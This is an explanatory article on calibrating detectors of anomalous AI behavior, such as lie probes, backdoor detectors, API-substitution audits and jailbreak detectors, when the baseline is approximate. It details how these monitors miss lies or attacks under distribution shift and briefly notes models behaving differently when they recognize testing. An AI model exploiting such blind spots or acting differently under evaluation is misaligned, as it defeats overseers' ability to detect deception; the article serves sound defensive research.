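# Calibrating detectors of anomalous model behavior when the baseline is only approximate

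## What is a baseline, and why is it only approximate?

Anomaly detection for AI models looks for behavior that an honest, untampered and unchanged model would not show. Researchers and auditors use it to check whether a model is lying, whether someone has altered or swapped it, and whether a deployed system's behavior has drifted. In most methods, a detector computes a number from a model's output, internal state or weights and compares it with the numbers that normal behavior would produce in the same setting. The distribution of those normal numbers is the baseline. Almost nobody has the true baseline, so detectors use approximations, and errors in an approximation cause false alarms or missed detections.

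### A lie detector and its vocabulary

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) compared four lie detectors for language models. One of them uses a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. They paired statements of fact with instructions to be honest or to deceive, then trained a classifier on the activations at one layer to distinguish the two conditions. The classifier scores each token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer. The average is the answer's anomaly score, and a higher score means a more unusual answer. To set the threshold, they ran the detector on completions from Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions with answers, and chose the score that 1% of those completions exceed. The detector flags any answer that scores above it.

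For a single answer, the null hypothesis is that the answer is honest and its score is a draw from the baseline. The p-value is the probability that such a draw would score at least as high as the answer did. If 3 in 1,000 honest answers score that high, the p-value is 0.003, and flagging every answer with a p-value of 0.01 or less means flagging those that score in the top 1% of honest scores. Strictly, a tiny p-value is evidence that the score did not come from the Alpaca distribution. The operator wants to reject the claim that the answer is honest, and a tiny p-value supports doing so only to the extent that Alpaca completions score like the honest answers the model gives in deployment.

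Because of that gap, we distinguish two false-alarm rates. The nominal rate is the share of honest answers that the threshold was meant to flag, here 1%. The realized rate is the share of honest answers it flags in use. The detection rate is the share of lies that score above the threshold.

Papers often report AUROC instead, the probability that a random lie scores above a random honest answer. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not on a threshold, so it can be high even when the detector misses most lies at the threshold in use. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents that use tools, a probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979 but caught only 56.8% of the positive cases at a 2% false-alarm rate and 18.9% at 1%. AUROC also doesn't reflect one class of baseline error. If every score in deployment, honest or not, rises by the same amount, AUROC stays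 the same but the false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold increases.

The false discovery rate is the expected share of flagged answers that are honest. Unlike the false-alarm rate and the detection rate, it depends on how common lies are.

### Two places where normal data enter

A detector can use presumed-normal data twice, and the two uses fail differently. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, a study of detectors for jailbreaks (prompts that talk a model out of its safety training), keep them apart in the notation. They write the score of an input x as s(x; R), where R is the reference set: whatever data the detector needs in order to compute a score at all. The threshold for a nominal false-alarm rate α is then

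τ = Q₁₋α({ s(x; R) : x in C }),

the value that a share α of the scores in C exceed. C is the calibration set. For the lie detector, R is the collection of factual statements with honest and deceptive instructions, and C is Alpaca.

Changing the calibration set C moves the threshold but leaves every answer's score the same. Changing the reference set R changes both the scores and the threshold, because the calibration cases are scored with the same function. A better calibration set can therefore correct the false-alarm rate but not a bad ordering of the answers. If the reference set makes some kinds of lie look ordinary, no threshold will separate them from honest answers.

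Reference data can serve as a baseline without anyone thinking of them as one. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes lie probes whose input features are first standardized, meaning shifted and rescaled using a dataset's averages and spreads. The main version takes these statistics from the training data, "which is what a deployed auditor has". The paper also recomputes them on the new transcripts to diagnose how far the features have moved. By contrast, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) uses an explicit reference set of held-out samples verified as clean.

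Both sets can also consist of whole models. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for backdoors, hidden trigger phrases that switch a model into misbehavior. Khilar measures how strongly a fine-tune (further training of an existing base model) changed the model's response to each token in the vocabulary. The raw measurements are nearly useless because many of the same tokens stand out in unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base, with a correlation of 0.78 between two of them. Khilar therefore uses five clean fine-tunes as reference data, computes the measurement for all ten pairs, and expresses each token's value in the suspect model as a number of standard deviations from the clean average. The alarm threshold is the highest value produced by any model in a separate set of clean models.

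The calibration scores must also be computed in the same way as the scores the detector compares with the threshold. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code for an earlier version of their probe set the threshold using single-token scores pooled across all the calibration answers, but applied it to averages over whole answers. When they recomputed the threshold from averages, detection on one role-playing dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%.

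### The ideal baseline and what stands in for it

**Deception.** The ideal baseline for a lie detector is the distribution of its scores over the honest answers this particular model gives in deployment, including those it gives when it could gain by lying. Collecting those scores requires knowing which answers were honest, which is what the detector is supposed to determine. Cooney and colleagues face the same problem when they build test cases. They define a lie as a statement the model believes to be false, so they must show that the model believes otherwise, which is already a form of lie detection. They add that there are no real examples to learn from of highly capable misaligned models, the systems that matter most. The substitute is instruction data, which are plentiful and presumably honest, but few of the examples put a model under any pressure.

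**Tampering.** Suppose a company sells access to a well-known open model through an API, and a customer suspects it of serving a cheaper model. The ideal baseline is the output of the promised model on the company's own hardware and software, which the customer can't inspect. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) instead use a copy of the model that they run locally. For each prompt they take one response from the API and many from the copy, score them all, and record where the API's response ranks. Their null hypothesis is that the two models give every possible response the same probability, for every prompt and with the same decoding settings (such as temperature, which controls randomness). If so, the ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the test rejects the null when the p-value for an even spread is below 0.05. This assumes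 that the local copy is faithful to the promised model. For an auditor who holds the weights, as in Khilar's case, the baseline would ideally be a model fine-tuned on the same data with the same recipe, but without the poison. Only the attacker could supply that model, which is why a handful of clean fine-tunes serve as the baseline instead.

Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, gives the general form of a drift alarm, which is raised at the first time t when a statistic of all the scores so far exceeds a limit b. The limit is chosen to control false alarms under a "reference regime". Ideally that regime would be the unchanged system's behavior on today's inputs. In practice it is a set of earlier outputs, such as last month's, because the old system never saw today's inputs and may no longer be available to run on them. Xie lists prompts, users, retrieved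 documents and the model itself as things that change in the meantime.

The tool that measures a model's behavior can also change. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) monitors a product by having a second language model grade its outputs. The baseline is the average grade over earlier, presumably healthy items, estimated once, with an allowance of 0.05 for calibration noise. But the grader is also accessed through an API, and its provider can update it without notice.

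A model's past outputs can be a poor baseline even two weeks later. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) reports that the scores Grok 4 gave to one test prompt through its web interface in October 2025 ranged from 10 to 92, with a mean of 33.2. Two weeks later, with no documented change of version, they ranged from 70 to 75. Through the API, the mean was 24.8 both times. An auditor with only the API record would have had a stable baseline, but for a product that most users never use.

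### Five kinds of mismatch

A stand-in for the baseline can be inaccurate for five reasons: the inputs differ, the provider serves the model differently, there are too few calibration cases, some of those cases are anomalous, and the model behaves differently when it is tested.

The most familiar problem is that the inputs used for calibration differ from those the detector sees later. Curated instructions don't read like what people type into a chatbot, and even smaller differences can affect a threshold. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) reports a text-similarity guardrail for AI agents whose threshold gave no alerts on 192 calibration replies for either of two models. When the request templates and source formats changed, it flagged 15 of 192 legitimate replies for one model and 69 of 192 for the other. Sometimes the difference is deliberate. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection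 for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) train detectors of unusual internal processing on easy questions with trusted answers, because people can't check the answers to the hard ones. When a detector scores whole models, differences in how they were trained can cause the same problem. Two of Khilar's clean models raised false alarms only because they had trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate.

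Changes in how a model is served can alter measurements of it even when the model itself stays the same. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks and found that its next-token probabilities fluctuated. Providers process requests in batches, so other people's traffic affects the arithmetic, and successive requests may go to different chips. The differences between providers are larger. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, flagged differences in 14 of 15 pairs of providers offering the same model, and traced them to low-level code and quantization (storing the weights at lower precision to save money). Whether such a change is harmless depends on what the auditor is looking for. Zhu and colleagues count quantization as a substitution worth catching, but an auditor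 looking for a backdoor would treat it as noise.

A threshold set from a small calibration set depends heavily on which examples happen to be in it. With 200 honest answers, a 1% threshold depends on the two or three highest scores, and a 0.1% threshold can't be estimated directly, since the expected number of answers beyond it is 0.2. Tehabsim and colleagues, who set some of their thresholds on 200 prompts at a nominal 5%, treated realized rates of up to about 9% as consistent with chance. Khilar's threshold for one family of models is based on a single clean model. A sample can also be too small to measure the false-alarm rate directly. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), a framework for auditing model providers, none of the few thousand benign requests set off an alarm, so the estimate of fewer than 1 in 100,000 comes from a curve fitted to the tail of the benign scores and is reliable only if the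 curve has the right shape beyond the data.

Hidden anomalies in the calibration set have the opposite effect, making missed detections more likely. Suppose a detector is calibrated on 1,000 supposedly honest answers with a 1% threshold. Ten unnoticed lies with high scores are enough to fill all the places above the threshold, and a new lie then has to outscore other lies to be flagged. This is a practical risk. When Cooney and colleagues ran an automated check on a public lie-detection dataset, its results conflicted with 13% of the labels on answers marked honest. Monitors of gradual decline face a similar problem that doesn't come from labels. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that reasoning worsens from the first turn as a conversation grows, so a monitor has no healthy stretch to learn from.

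Finally, a model may recognize that it is being tested and behave differently, in which case the calibration data show only how it behaves during tests. Collecting more data from tests it recognizes would not correct this.

### Why small errors matter when anomalies are rare

Tehabsim and colleagues note that even modest false-alarm rates become a burden when nearly all inputs are benign. For example, suppose a lie detector scores 1,000,000 honest transcripts and 100 deceptive ones, and catches 80% of the deceptive ones even if the honest transcripts' scores change.

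| Realized false-alarm rate | False alarms | Lies caught | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 80 | 7.4% |
| 0.48% | 4,800 | 80 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 80 | 0.8% |

Even when the detector flags only 0.1% of honest transcripts, its false discovery rate is 92.6%. Reviewers may find that tolerable, because they read 13 or 14 flagged transcripts for each lie they find. At 0.48%, they read 61. The two rates differ by less than four honest transcripts in a thousand, which is too small a difference to detect in a calibration set of a few hundred.

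A wrong baseline also misleads anyone who counts flags to estimate how much deception there is. An operator who believes the nominal false-alarm rate of 0.1% expects about 1,000 false alarms. If the actual rate is 0.48% and the detector raises 4,880 flags, the operator would naturally conclude that about 3,880 of them are lies, even though the traffic contains only 100 lies.

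## How much can a wrong baseline change false alarms and missed detections?

If a detector's scores follow a bell curve and honest answers in deployment score half a standard deviation higher on average than the calibration answers, a nominal false-alarm rate of 0.1% becomes the 0.48% of the last example. This is a modest error, since the two distributions still overlap by about 80%. The same error multiplies the false-alarm rate by less at a looser threshold, but an error a tenth as large can make a test that pools many answers unreliable.

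### A bound that holds for any detector

Total variation distance measures how far apart two distributions are. Take any event, such as a score landing above 2.3, and compare the probabilities that the two distributions give it. The distance is the largest difference over all possible events:

d(P, Q) = max over A of |P(A) − Q(A)|.

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same score.

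Let Q be the assumed baseline and P the true one. An alarm is an event too, namely a score above the threshold. The tester chose the threshold so that this event has probability α under Q, and its probability under P is the realized false-alarm rate. The two probabilities can't differ by more than d, so

α − d ≤ realized rate ≤ α + d.

This bound holds for any score distribution and any detector. But it is weak for strict thresholds, because d is added to α and doesn't shrink with it. When d is 0.01, a nominal false alarm rate of 5% can rise to at most 6%, but a nominal rate of 0.1% can rise to 1.1%, which is eleven times as many false alarms.

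This happens, for example, if 1% of honest answers in deployment are in a language missing from the calibration set and the detector gives every one of them an extreme score, while the other 99% behave exactly as they did in calibration. The distance is then about 0.01, and the realized false-alarm rate is 1.099%, with 0.099% from the familiar answers and 1% from the unfamiliar ones.

The bound also applies only to false alarms. Two very close baselines can still lead to very different detection rates, for example when the calibration set contains unnoticed lies. Suppose scores for honest answers have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and scores for lies have mean 3 and the same standard deviation. If 1 in 100 calibration answers is a lie, the contaminated baseline is within 0.009 of the true one. But at a nominal false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the detection rate falls from 46% to about 10%.

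### How close do real tests come to the bound?

Statisticians have worked out how tight this bound is for randomization tests, which compare real data with artificial data drawn from an assumed baseline. Berrett, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders*, applied such a test to a bike-sharing scheme in Washington, D.C. They asked whether the length of a ride depends on the type of customer once the route and the time of day are known. From other months' rides they estimated how long rides usually take on each route at each hour, and then drew M artificial sets of ride times from that estimate. The p-value is

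p = (1 + number of artificial sets scoring at least as high as the real one) / (M + 1).

The API test by Zhu and colleagues works in a similar way, with a local copy of the model supplying the artificial responses.

To prove the upper bound, we first replace the real data with one more artificial set. All M + 1 sets then come from the same distribution, so the p-value is at or below α with probability at most α. Putting the real data back changes the probability of any event by at most the total variation distance between the true and assumed baselines for the whole sample, so the false-alarm rate is at most α plus that distance.

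Berrett and colleagues also proved a nearly matching lower bound. For some choice of test statistic and some α, the excess is at least the distance minus a term of about 0.5√(log M / M), which vanishes as M, the number of artificial sets, grows. *Maxway CRT* (Li and Liu, 2023) proves a similar pair of bounds for a variant of the test. Any smaller guarantee therefore has to use some fact about the particular statistic or mismatch.

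The statistic that reaches this bound is designed to distinguish the true baseline from the assumed one. Li and Liu note that this isn't a typical choice, and Berrett and colleagues expect simple statistics such as a correlation to be more robust. The bound may therefore be pessimistic for a detector that looks for one specific behavior. It is less likely to be pessimistic for a general anomaly detector, which flags any departure from its reference data, including a mismatch between that data and deployment.

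The bound is also looser than necessary when a tester computes the distance between the texts, because only the distance between the score distributions matters for the alarm. Instruction data and chat logs may be so easy to tell apart that the distance between the texts is near 1, even if a lie detector scores them almost identically. Barber, Candès and Samworth (2019), in *Robust inference with knockoffs*, make the equivalent point about knockoffs, a method that gives every candidate variable an artificial double and uses the doubles to estimate how many selected variables are false discoveries. The method's statistics keep only a coarse summary of the data, so a close match on the full data is sufficient for error control but not necessary.

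The inflation can still be large with ordinary statistics. In one simulation from *Multivariate conditional randomisation tests with unknown covariate parameters* (Lin, Xie and colleagues, 2025), a nominal 5% test rejected a true null hypothesis 17.8% of the time. The assumed family of distributions was correct, and the only error came from estimating its parameters on the same data used for the test. Only the real data must reproduce those estimates exactly, so the real and artificial data aren't interchangeable. The direction of this error is hard to predict. When Berrett and colleagues reused their data in a simpler setting, the test rejected slightly too rarely in small samples.

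For strict thresholds, a bound on a ratio would be more useful than a bound on a difference. If no score is more than e^ε times as likely in deployment as in calibration, the realized false-alarm rate is at most e^ε times the nominal rate at every threshold. With ε = 0.1, a nominal rate of 0.1% could rise only to about 0.11%. Barber and colleagues proved a similar result for the false discovery rate. A target of q becomes at most q·e^ε, counting only the false discoveries whose artificial doubles have a mismatch of ε or less, and they give a nearly matching lower bound. But the ratio has to stay small among the highest scores, where calibration data are scarcest, and it doesn't stay small for two bell curves with different means.

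### Errors in the mean, the spread and the tail

If scores are normally distributed, the effect of a wrong baseline can be computed exactly. Suppose the assumed baseline has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The thresholds for nominal false-alarm rates of 5%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% are then 1.645, 2.326, 3.090 and 3.719. If honest scores in deployment have mean 0.5 instead, the 1% threshold is only 1.826 standard deviations above their mean, and 3.4% of honest answers exceed it. If the mean is right but the standard deviation is 1.33, the same threshold is 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, and 4.0% of honest answers exceed it.

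| True distribution of honest scores | Nominal 5% | Nominal 1% | Nominal 0.1% | Nominal 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 0.5, spread 1 | 12.6% | 3.4% | 0.48% | 0.064% |
| Mean 0, spread 1.33 | 10.8% | 4.0% | 1.0% | 0.26% |
| Mean 0, spread 1, heavier tails | 4.8% | 1.3% | 0.31% | 0.098% |

The bottom row uses a Student t-distribution with 10 degrees of freedom, rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. It looks much like a normal distribution but produces extreme values more often.

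The wrong mean and the wrong spread both inflate the false-alarm rate by a larger factor as the threshold tightens. With the wrong mean, the realized rate is 2.5 times the nominal rate at 5% and 6.4 times at 0.01%. With the wrong spread, it is 2.2 times at 5% and 26 times at 0.01%. The factor grows because a stricter threshold keeps only the scores with the highest density ratio, meaning how much more likely a score is in deployment than in calibration. When the mean is off by 0.5, the ratio at score x is e^(0.5x − 0.125), so it rises with x. When the spread is too small, the exponent grows with the square of x, so this error inflates the rate less than the wrong mean at 5% but far more at 0.01%.

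The total variation distance is larger for the wrong mean (0.20) than for the wrong spread (0.14), but at a nominal rate of 0.1% the wrong spread causes twice as many false alarms. Both realized rates are far below the general bound, which is roughly 20% for the wrong mean and 14% for the wrong spread. A tester who knows something about the form of the error can therefore derive a much tighter bound, but only if that knowledge extends to the tail.

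A check is most likely to miss the heavy-tailed case. A tester who measures the false-alarm rate at a nominal 5% finds 4.8% and concludes that the detector raises no more false alarms than intended. But at a nominal 0.1%, the same detector raises three times as many as intended. Comparing means and standard deviations wouldn't reveal the problem either, because both are correct.

### When the assumed baseline is too wide

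The tester can also overestimate the spread, for example by assuming a standard deviation of 1.33 when the true one is 1. This could happen if the calibration set mixes many kinds of text and the deployed system handles only one. The threshold for a nominal 1% false alarm rate is then 3.09 instead of 2.33. In this example, the anomalies have mean 3 and standard deviation 1.

| Nominal rate | Realized false-alarm rate | Detection with the correct spread | Detection with the assumed spread |
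|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.4% | 91% | 79% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 75% | 46% |
| 0.1% | 0.002% | 46% | 13% |

When the baseline is too wide, the harm is again greater at strict thresholds, and harder to notice. Reviewers tell the operator when they have to read too many false alarms, but they never see the lies that the detector misses. With a baseline this wide, their queue is short and contains mostly genuine cases, so the low false-alarm rate may look like a sign of quality.

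Much smaller errors in the spread can matter when a tester sets the threshold to control the false discovery rate. Jin and Cai, in *Estimating the Null and the Proportion of non-Null Effects*, simulated 9,000 normal cases with mean 0 and 1,000 anomalies with mean 2, all with a standard deviation of 0.95. They searched for the anomalies at a target false discovery rate of 5%, once with the correct spread and once assuming a spread of 1, and found considerably different numbers. A direct calculation for their set-up gives about 140 with the correct spread and about 75 with the assumed one, so a 5% error in the spread loses nearly half of the discoveries. The procedure adds to the loss because its threshold depends on the p-values. When the anomalies look less extreme, fewer p-values are small, and the procedure sets a stricter threshold.

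### Tests on whole batches

Many audits, such as drift monitors and API tests, pool hundreds or thousands of scores and check whether together they fit the baseline. Pooling makes small changes detectable, but it also makes the test sensitive to small errors in the baseline.

Suppose honest scores have a standard deviation of 1 and the assumed mean is too low by 0.05. For a single score that hardly matters. The average of n scores, however, has a standard error of 1/√n, so the baseline error measured in standard errors is 0.05√n. A one-sided test of the average at a nominal 5% then flags an honest model this often:

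| Scores in the batch | Baseline error in standard errors | Total variation distance for the batch | Realized false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 5.5% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 12.6% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 0.57 | 47% |
| 10,000 | 5 | 0.99 | 99.96% |

Collecting more data makes this test less trustworthy, which is unusual. Random error shrinks as the batch grows, but the baseline error doesn't. The two errors are equal at 400 scores, and beyond that the baseline error is larger. With 10,000 scores, the test correctly rejects the claim that honest scores average exactly 0, but the operator wanted to know whether the model had changed.

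An error in the other direction hides real changes. If the assumed mean is too high by 0.05 and the model then drifts upward by 0.05, the new scores match the assumed baseline, so the test flags the drift 5% of the time whether it has 100 scores or a million. With the correct mean and 10,000 scores, the test would almost always detect the drift.

In a simulation in *Pearson Chi-squared Conditional Randomization Test* (2021), the assumed standard deviation was off by 4%, so the distance between the assumed and true distributions was at most 0.027 for a single case. But the test pools a whole sample, and at a nominal false alarm rate of 10%, its actual rate was 59.5% with one way of setting the threshold and 18.6% with another. A version that allows for the mismatch in advance stayed below 10%.

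Theory gives a rough idea of how accurate a baseline must be for a given batch size. Berrett and colleagues show that when a tester fits a baseline with k parameters to N reference cases, the distance for a batch of n typically grows like √(nk/N). Keeping it small therefore requires a reference sample much larger than the batch size times the number of parameters. In their simulations, less reference data was enough. With 20 background variables and batches of 50, the false-alarm rate was already close to nominal once the reference sample was larger than the batch.

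The knockoff bounds also weaken as the number of cases grows. Suppose the true and assumed baselines differ by at most 1% in the relative likelihood of any two values of a variable, there are 100 variables, and the target false discovery rate is 10%. With 100 cases, the result of Barber and colleagues guarantees a false discovery rate of about 16% or less. With 10,000 cases, the bound is far above 100% and so provides no guarantee.

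Fan, Gao and Lv (2023) argue in *ARK* that worst-case results like this one can be much too pessimistic. They consider data that follow a t-distribution when the tester assumes a bell curve. The divergence that Barber and colleagues use grows in proportion to the sample size, so their guarantee eventually fails unless the true distribution gets closer to a bell curve as the sample grows. Fan and colleagues instead compare the values the procedure computes with those it would have computed from the correct baseline. Under some extra assumptions about the data, they prove that the false discovery rate stays under control for a much wider range of t-distributions.

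Both positions are reasonable, because the effect of batch size depends on the statistic and the kind of error. When a test uses the batch average, an error in the assumed mean matters more as the batch grows, which explains the poor results in the table above, but an error in the assumed spread has the same effect at any batch size. If the mean is right and the true standard deviation is 1.33 where the tester assumed 1, the false-alarm rate is 10.8% whether the batch has one score or 10,000. A general-purpose test that compares the whole shape of two distributions, however, detects any fixed difference, including one in spread, once the batch is large enough.

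### Ranking loss and threshold error

So far, the assumed baseline has been wrong but the anomalies have not changed. When a detector moves to a new setting, the scores of honest and anomalous answers can both change, and whether a new threshold helps depends on how they change. If the detector still ranks anomalies above honest answers as well as before, the problem is a threshold error, and AUROC stays about the same while the false alarm or detection rate changes. If honest and anomalous scores overlap more than before, the problem is ranking loss, and AUROC falls.

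The table below starts from a detector whose scores average 0 on honest answers and 3 on lies, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. Its threshold is set for a 1% false alarm rate. Recalibrating means using honest answers from the new setting to choose a threshold that restores that rate.

| What changes in deployment | AUROC | False alarms at the old threshold | Detection at the old threshold | Detection after recalibration |
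|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.983 | 1% | 75% | 75% |
| All scores rise by 0.5 | 0.983 | 3.4% | 88% | 75% |
| Only honest scores rise by 0.5 | 0.961 | 3.4% | 75% | 57% |
| Honest scores spread out to 1.33 | 0.964 | 4.0% | 75% | 46% |

Recalibration fully corrects the uniform rise. In the two rows with ranking loss, it brings false alarms back to 1% but lowers detection, and no other threshold would detect more at that false-alarm rate. The 46% in the bottom row comes from a threshold of 3.09, the same threshold that was a mistake in the example of the overly wide baseline. A better calibration set would have recovered the missed lies in that example, but here the threshold is already correct, so recovering them would require a better score.

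AUROC drops by only about 0.02 in those two rows while detection drops by 18 and 29 percentage points, so AUROC is a poor measure of how much ranking loss matters at a strict threshold. A low detection rate alone is not evidence of a wrong baseline, as the falsification probe in *AgentDecept* showed. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a study of monitors for AI agents, one monitor had an AUROC of 0.957 but caught 64% of the target behavior at a threshold set to keep false alarms within 5%.

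Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, tested a detector that checks texts for violations of written rules. They took the difference between a model's average activations on compliant texts and on violating ones as a direction, and scored each new text by how far its activations lie along it. AUROC was 0.952 within the domain that supplied the direction and 0.943 in other domains of regulation. But with a threshold fixed across domains, the false-alarm rate at 95% detection rose to between 77% and 94%, so they recommend keeping the direction and recalibrating the threshold for each domain. AUROC fell to 0.55 when they built the direction from safety data alone and tested it on compliance, and to 0.48 when they did the reverse. Both values are about what guessing would give, and recalibrating the threshold can't improve them.

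The best threshold can change a lot with the style of the text. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tested classifiers that use a model's activations to predict whether a medical answer is correct. For Llama-3-8B, the best cutoff on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.64 for answers in textbook style, 0.97 for patient style, 1.00 for clinical-note style and 0.04 for colloquial language. The cutoffs came from the test data, so they are the best possible in hindsight, and some of the variation is probably noise. Even so, a cutoff that works for clinical notes would be useless for colloquial text.

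The clearest case of ranking loss comes from *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026). Schwarz trained detectors of harmful requests on five models, using overtly harmful requests and everyday instructions. On held-out data of a similar kind, AUROC was between 0.996 and 0.999. It fell to between 0.701 and 0.860 on 70 pairs of requests, each pair on the same topic, with one request asking for harmful help and the other for legitimate work such as analyzing malware. At the old thresholds, the detectors still caught at least 94% of the harmful requests, but they also blocked between 69% and 99% of the legitimate ones. The same thresholds blocked at most 1.2% of a standard set of harmless prompts that merely sound dangerous, so testing on that set alone would not have revealed the problem.

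Recalibration helped only partly. With thresholds fitted to other pairs from the same collection, the average of the two error rates was still between 23% and 33%, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' activations contained enough information to do much better. When Schwarz trained new classifiers on matched pairs for three of the models, AUROC on held-out pairs was at least 0.98. Even without matched pairs for training, a different scoring method fitted to about 3,000 requests from 43 categories reached an AUROC of 0.945 to 0.974. The detectors needed a better reference set R and a better score, which a new calibration set C could not provide.

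Some of the apparent ranking loss may come from applying one threshold to topics that need different ones. In 83% to 93% of Schwarz's pairs, the harmful request scored higher than its legitimate partner, a better result than the AUROC over all requests would suggest. One explanation is that each topic shifts the scores of both partners, so that a legitimate question about malware outscores a harmful question about something milder. If so, setting a separate threshold for each topic would recover some of the loss, but a tester would need legitimate requests on every topic users might raise.

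## Do deception and jailbreak detectors keep their false-alarm rates on new text?

Deception and jailbreak detectors usually don't keep their false-alarm rates on new text if their thresholds were set on curated text. Jailbreak detectors with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% have flagged up to 30% of harmless prompts from real users. Recalibrating on real prompts removes most of the excess false alarms, but the detectors then catch far fewer jailbreaks. Many lie detectors also stop scoring lies higher than honest answers when the kind of lie changes, and then no threshold helps much.

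### Jailbreak detectors on real users' prompts

Tehabsim and colleagues tested five detectors on four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna. Four of the detectors use the model's internal computation. MTK compares a prompt's activations, layer by layer, with those of 1,600 stored prompts, half harmless and half malicious, and flags unusual patterns of neighbors. GradSafe compares gradients, which describe how training on a prompt would change the model's weights. HiddenDetect measures internal signals related to refusal. The linear probe is a simple classifier trained on MTK's stored prompts. The fifth detector, windowed perplexity, only measures how improbable the text is.

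They set each detector's threshold for a nominal 5% false-alarm rate, using 200 prompts from Dolly, a public set of curated instructions. They then tested the detectors on harmless prompts that people had typed into chatbots, 500 from ToxicChat and 500 from WildChat. On ToxicChat, MTK's false-alarm rate was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model. The linear probe, GradSafe and perplexity also exceeded 5% on ToxicChat for all four models, and HiddenDetect did for three. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded 5%.

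Most combinations had false-alarm rates above the roughly 9% that chance could produce with 200 calibration prompts, so chance doesn't explain the high rates. MTK raised fewer false alarms when its threshold came from equally small samples of ToxicChat, so the small calibration set doesn't explain them either. Some of the "harmless" WildChat prompts might be attacks, since an automatic process labeled them, but removing those with explicit signs of a jailbreak changed little.

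Part of the explanation is that Dolly prompts also appear among the harmless examples that MTK and the linear probe use as reference data. These two detectors therefore give other Dolly prompts unusually low anomaly scores, and a threshold set on those scores is too low for text from other sources. But perplexity uses no reference data, and its false-alarm rate on ToxicChat was still between 12.2% and 17.4%, so differences in the text itself must also contribute. Thresholds transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either, though not perfectly. An operator who has no traffic yet would probably do better to calibrate on someone else's chat logs than on curated instructions. The operator could also reweight the curated prompts to resemble real traffic, if the curated set contains similar prompts.

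### What recalibration costs

The same detectors caught far fewer attacks once their thresholds came from ToxicChat. The detection rates below are averages over twelve families of jailbreak.

| Detector and model | False alarms on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold | Detection, Dolly threshold | Detection, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, Llama-2 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Linear probe, Vicuna | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% |
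| GradSafe, Llama-2 | 7.8% | 77.5% | 69.7% |
| GradSafe, Mistral | 30.4% | 75.4% | 35.0% |
| HiddenDetect, Mistral | 2.6% | 3.7% | 9.4% |

The higher detection rates came with false-alarm rates above 5%. On Llama-2, the linear probe caught 95.4% of attacks but also flagged a fifth of harmless prompts. At the 5% false-alarm rate the operator asked for, its detection rate is closer to 70.5%. For HiddenDetect on Mistral, the threshold set on Dolly was too strict, so recalibration raised the detection rate instead, although the detector remained poor.

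Recalibrated MTK kept false alarms between 3.2% and 5.4% and caught between 55% and 74% of attacks on average. On Llama-2, however, it caught only 11.4% of one family of attacks, labeled SAA, at a false-alarm rate of 5.4%, even though the AUROC for that family was 0.942. Lowering the threshold slightly raised detection of that family to 100%, while false alarms rose to 7.6%, from 27 to 38 of the 500 harmless test prompts.

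Most of the SAA scores lie in a narrow band just below the threshold. If the scores had instead followed two bell curves with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.942 would imply about 72% detection at 5% false alarms. The ToxicChat thresholds come from about 1,000 prompts, so chance typically moves the realized false-alarm rate by about 0.7 percentage points in either direction. Because so many SAA scores are close to the threshold, SAA detection depends partly on which prompts were in the calibration set. On Llama-3, the gap between AUROC and detection is more stable. AUROC for SAA was 0.918 but detection was 0.2%, and small changes to the threshold don't raise it.

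The detectors do worse at a stricter threshold. At a nominal false-alarm rate of 1%, no detector that uses the model's internals caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average, even though average AUROC reached 0.962.

### Changing the reference set

Tehabsim and colleagues also changed the reference set MTK uses to compute its scores. Of the set's 800 malicious examples, 600 come from one public dataset. They replaced 200 of those 600 with SAA-like examples that were not in the test, then refitted the detector and recalibrated the threshold. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with other examples from the original dataset. Each figure is an average over three versions of the reference set.

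| Model | SAA detected, original set | SAA detected, control | SAA detected, SAA-like examples added | Other families, original set | Other families, SAA-like examples added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4.0% | 0.0% | 70.6% | 61.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 100% | 78.5% | 72.7% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% | 0.9% | 100% | 56.3% | 49.2% |
| Mistral | 43.8% | 35.7% | 32.4% | 47.2% | 9.5% |

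On three models, the new examples solved the intended problem, with modest losses elsewhere. On Mistral, they lowered detection of SAA and nearly eliminated detection of the other eleven families. Because the threshold was recalibrated each time, the operator would see the intended false-alarm rate and no sign that detection had changed.

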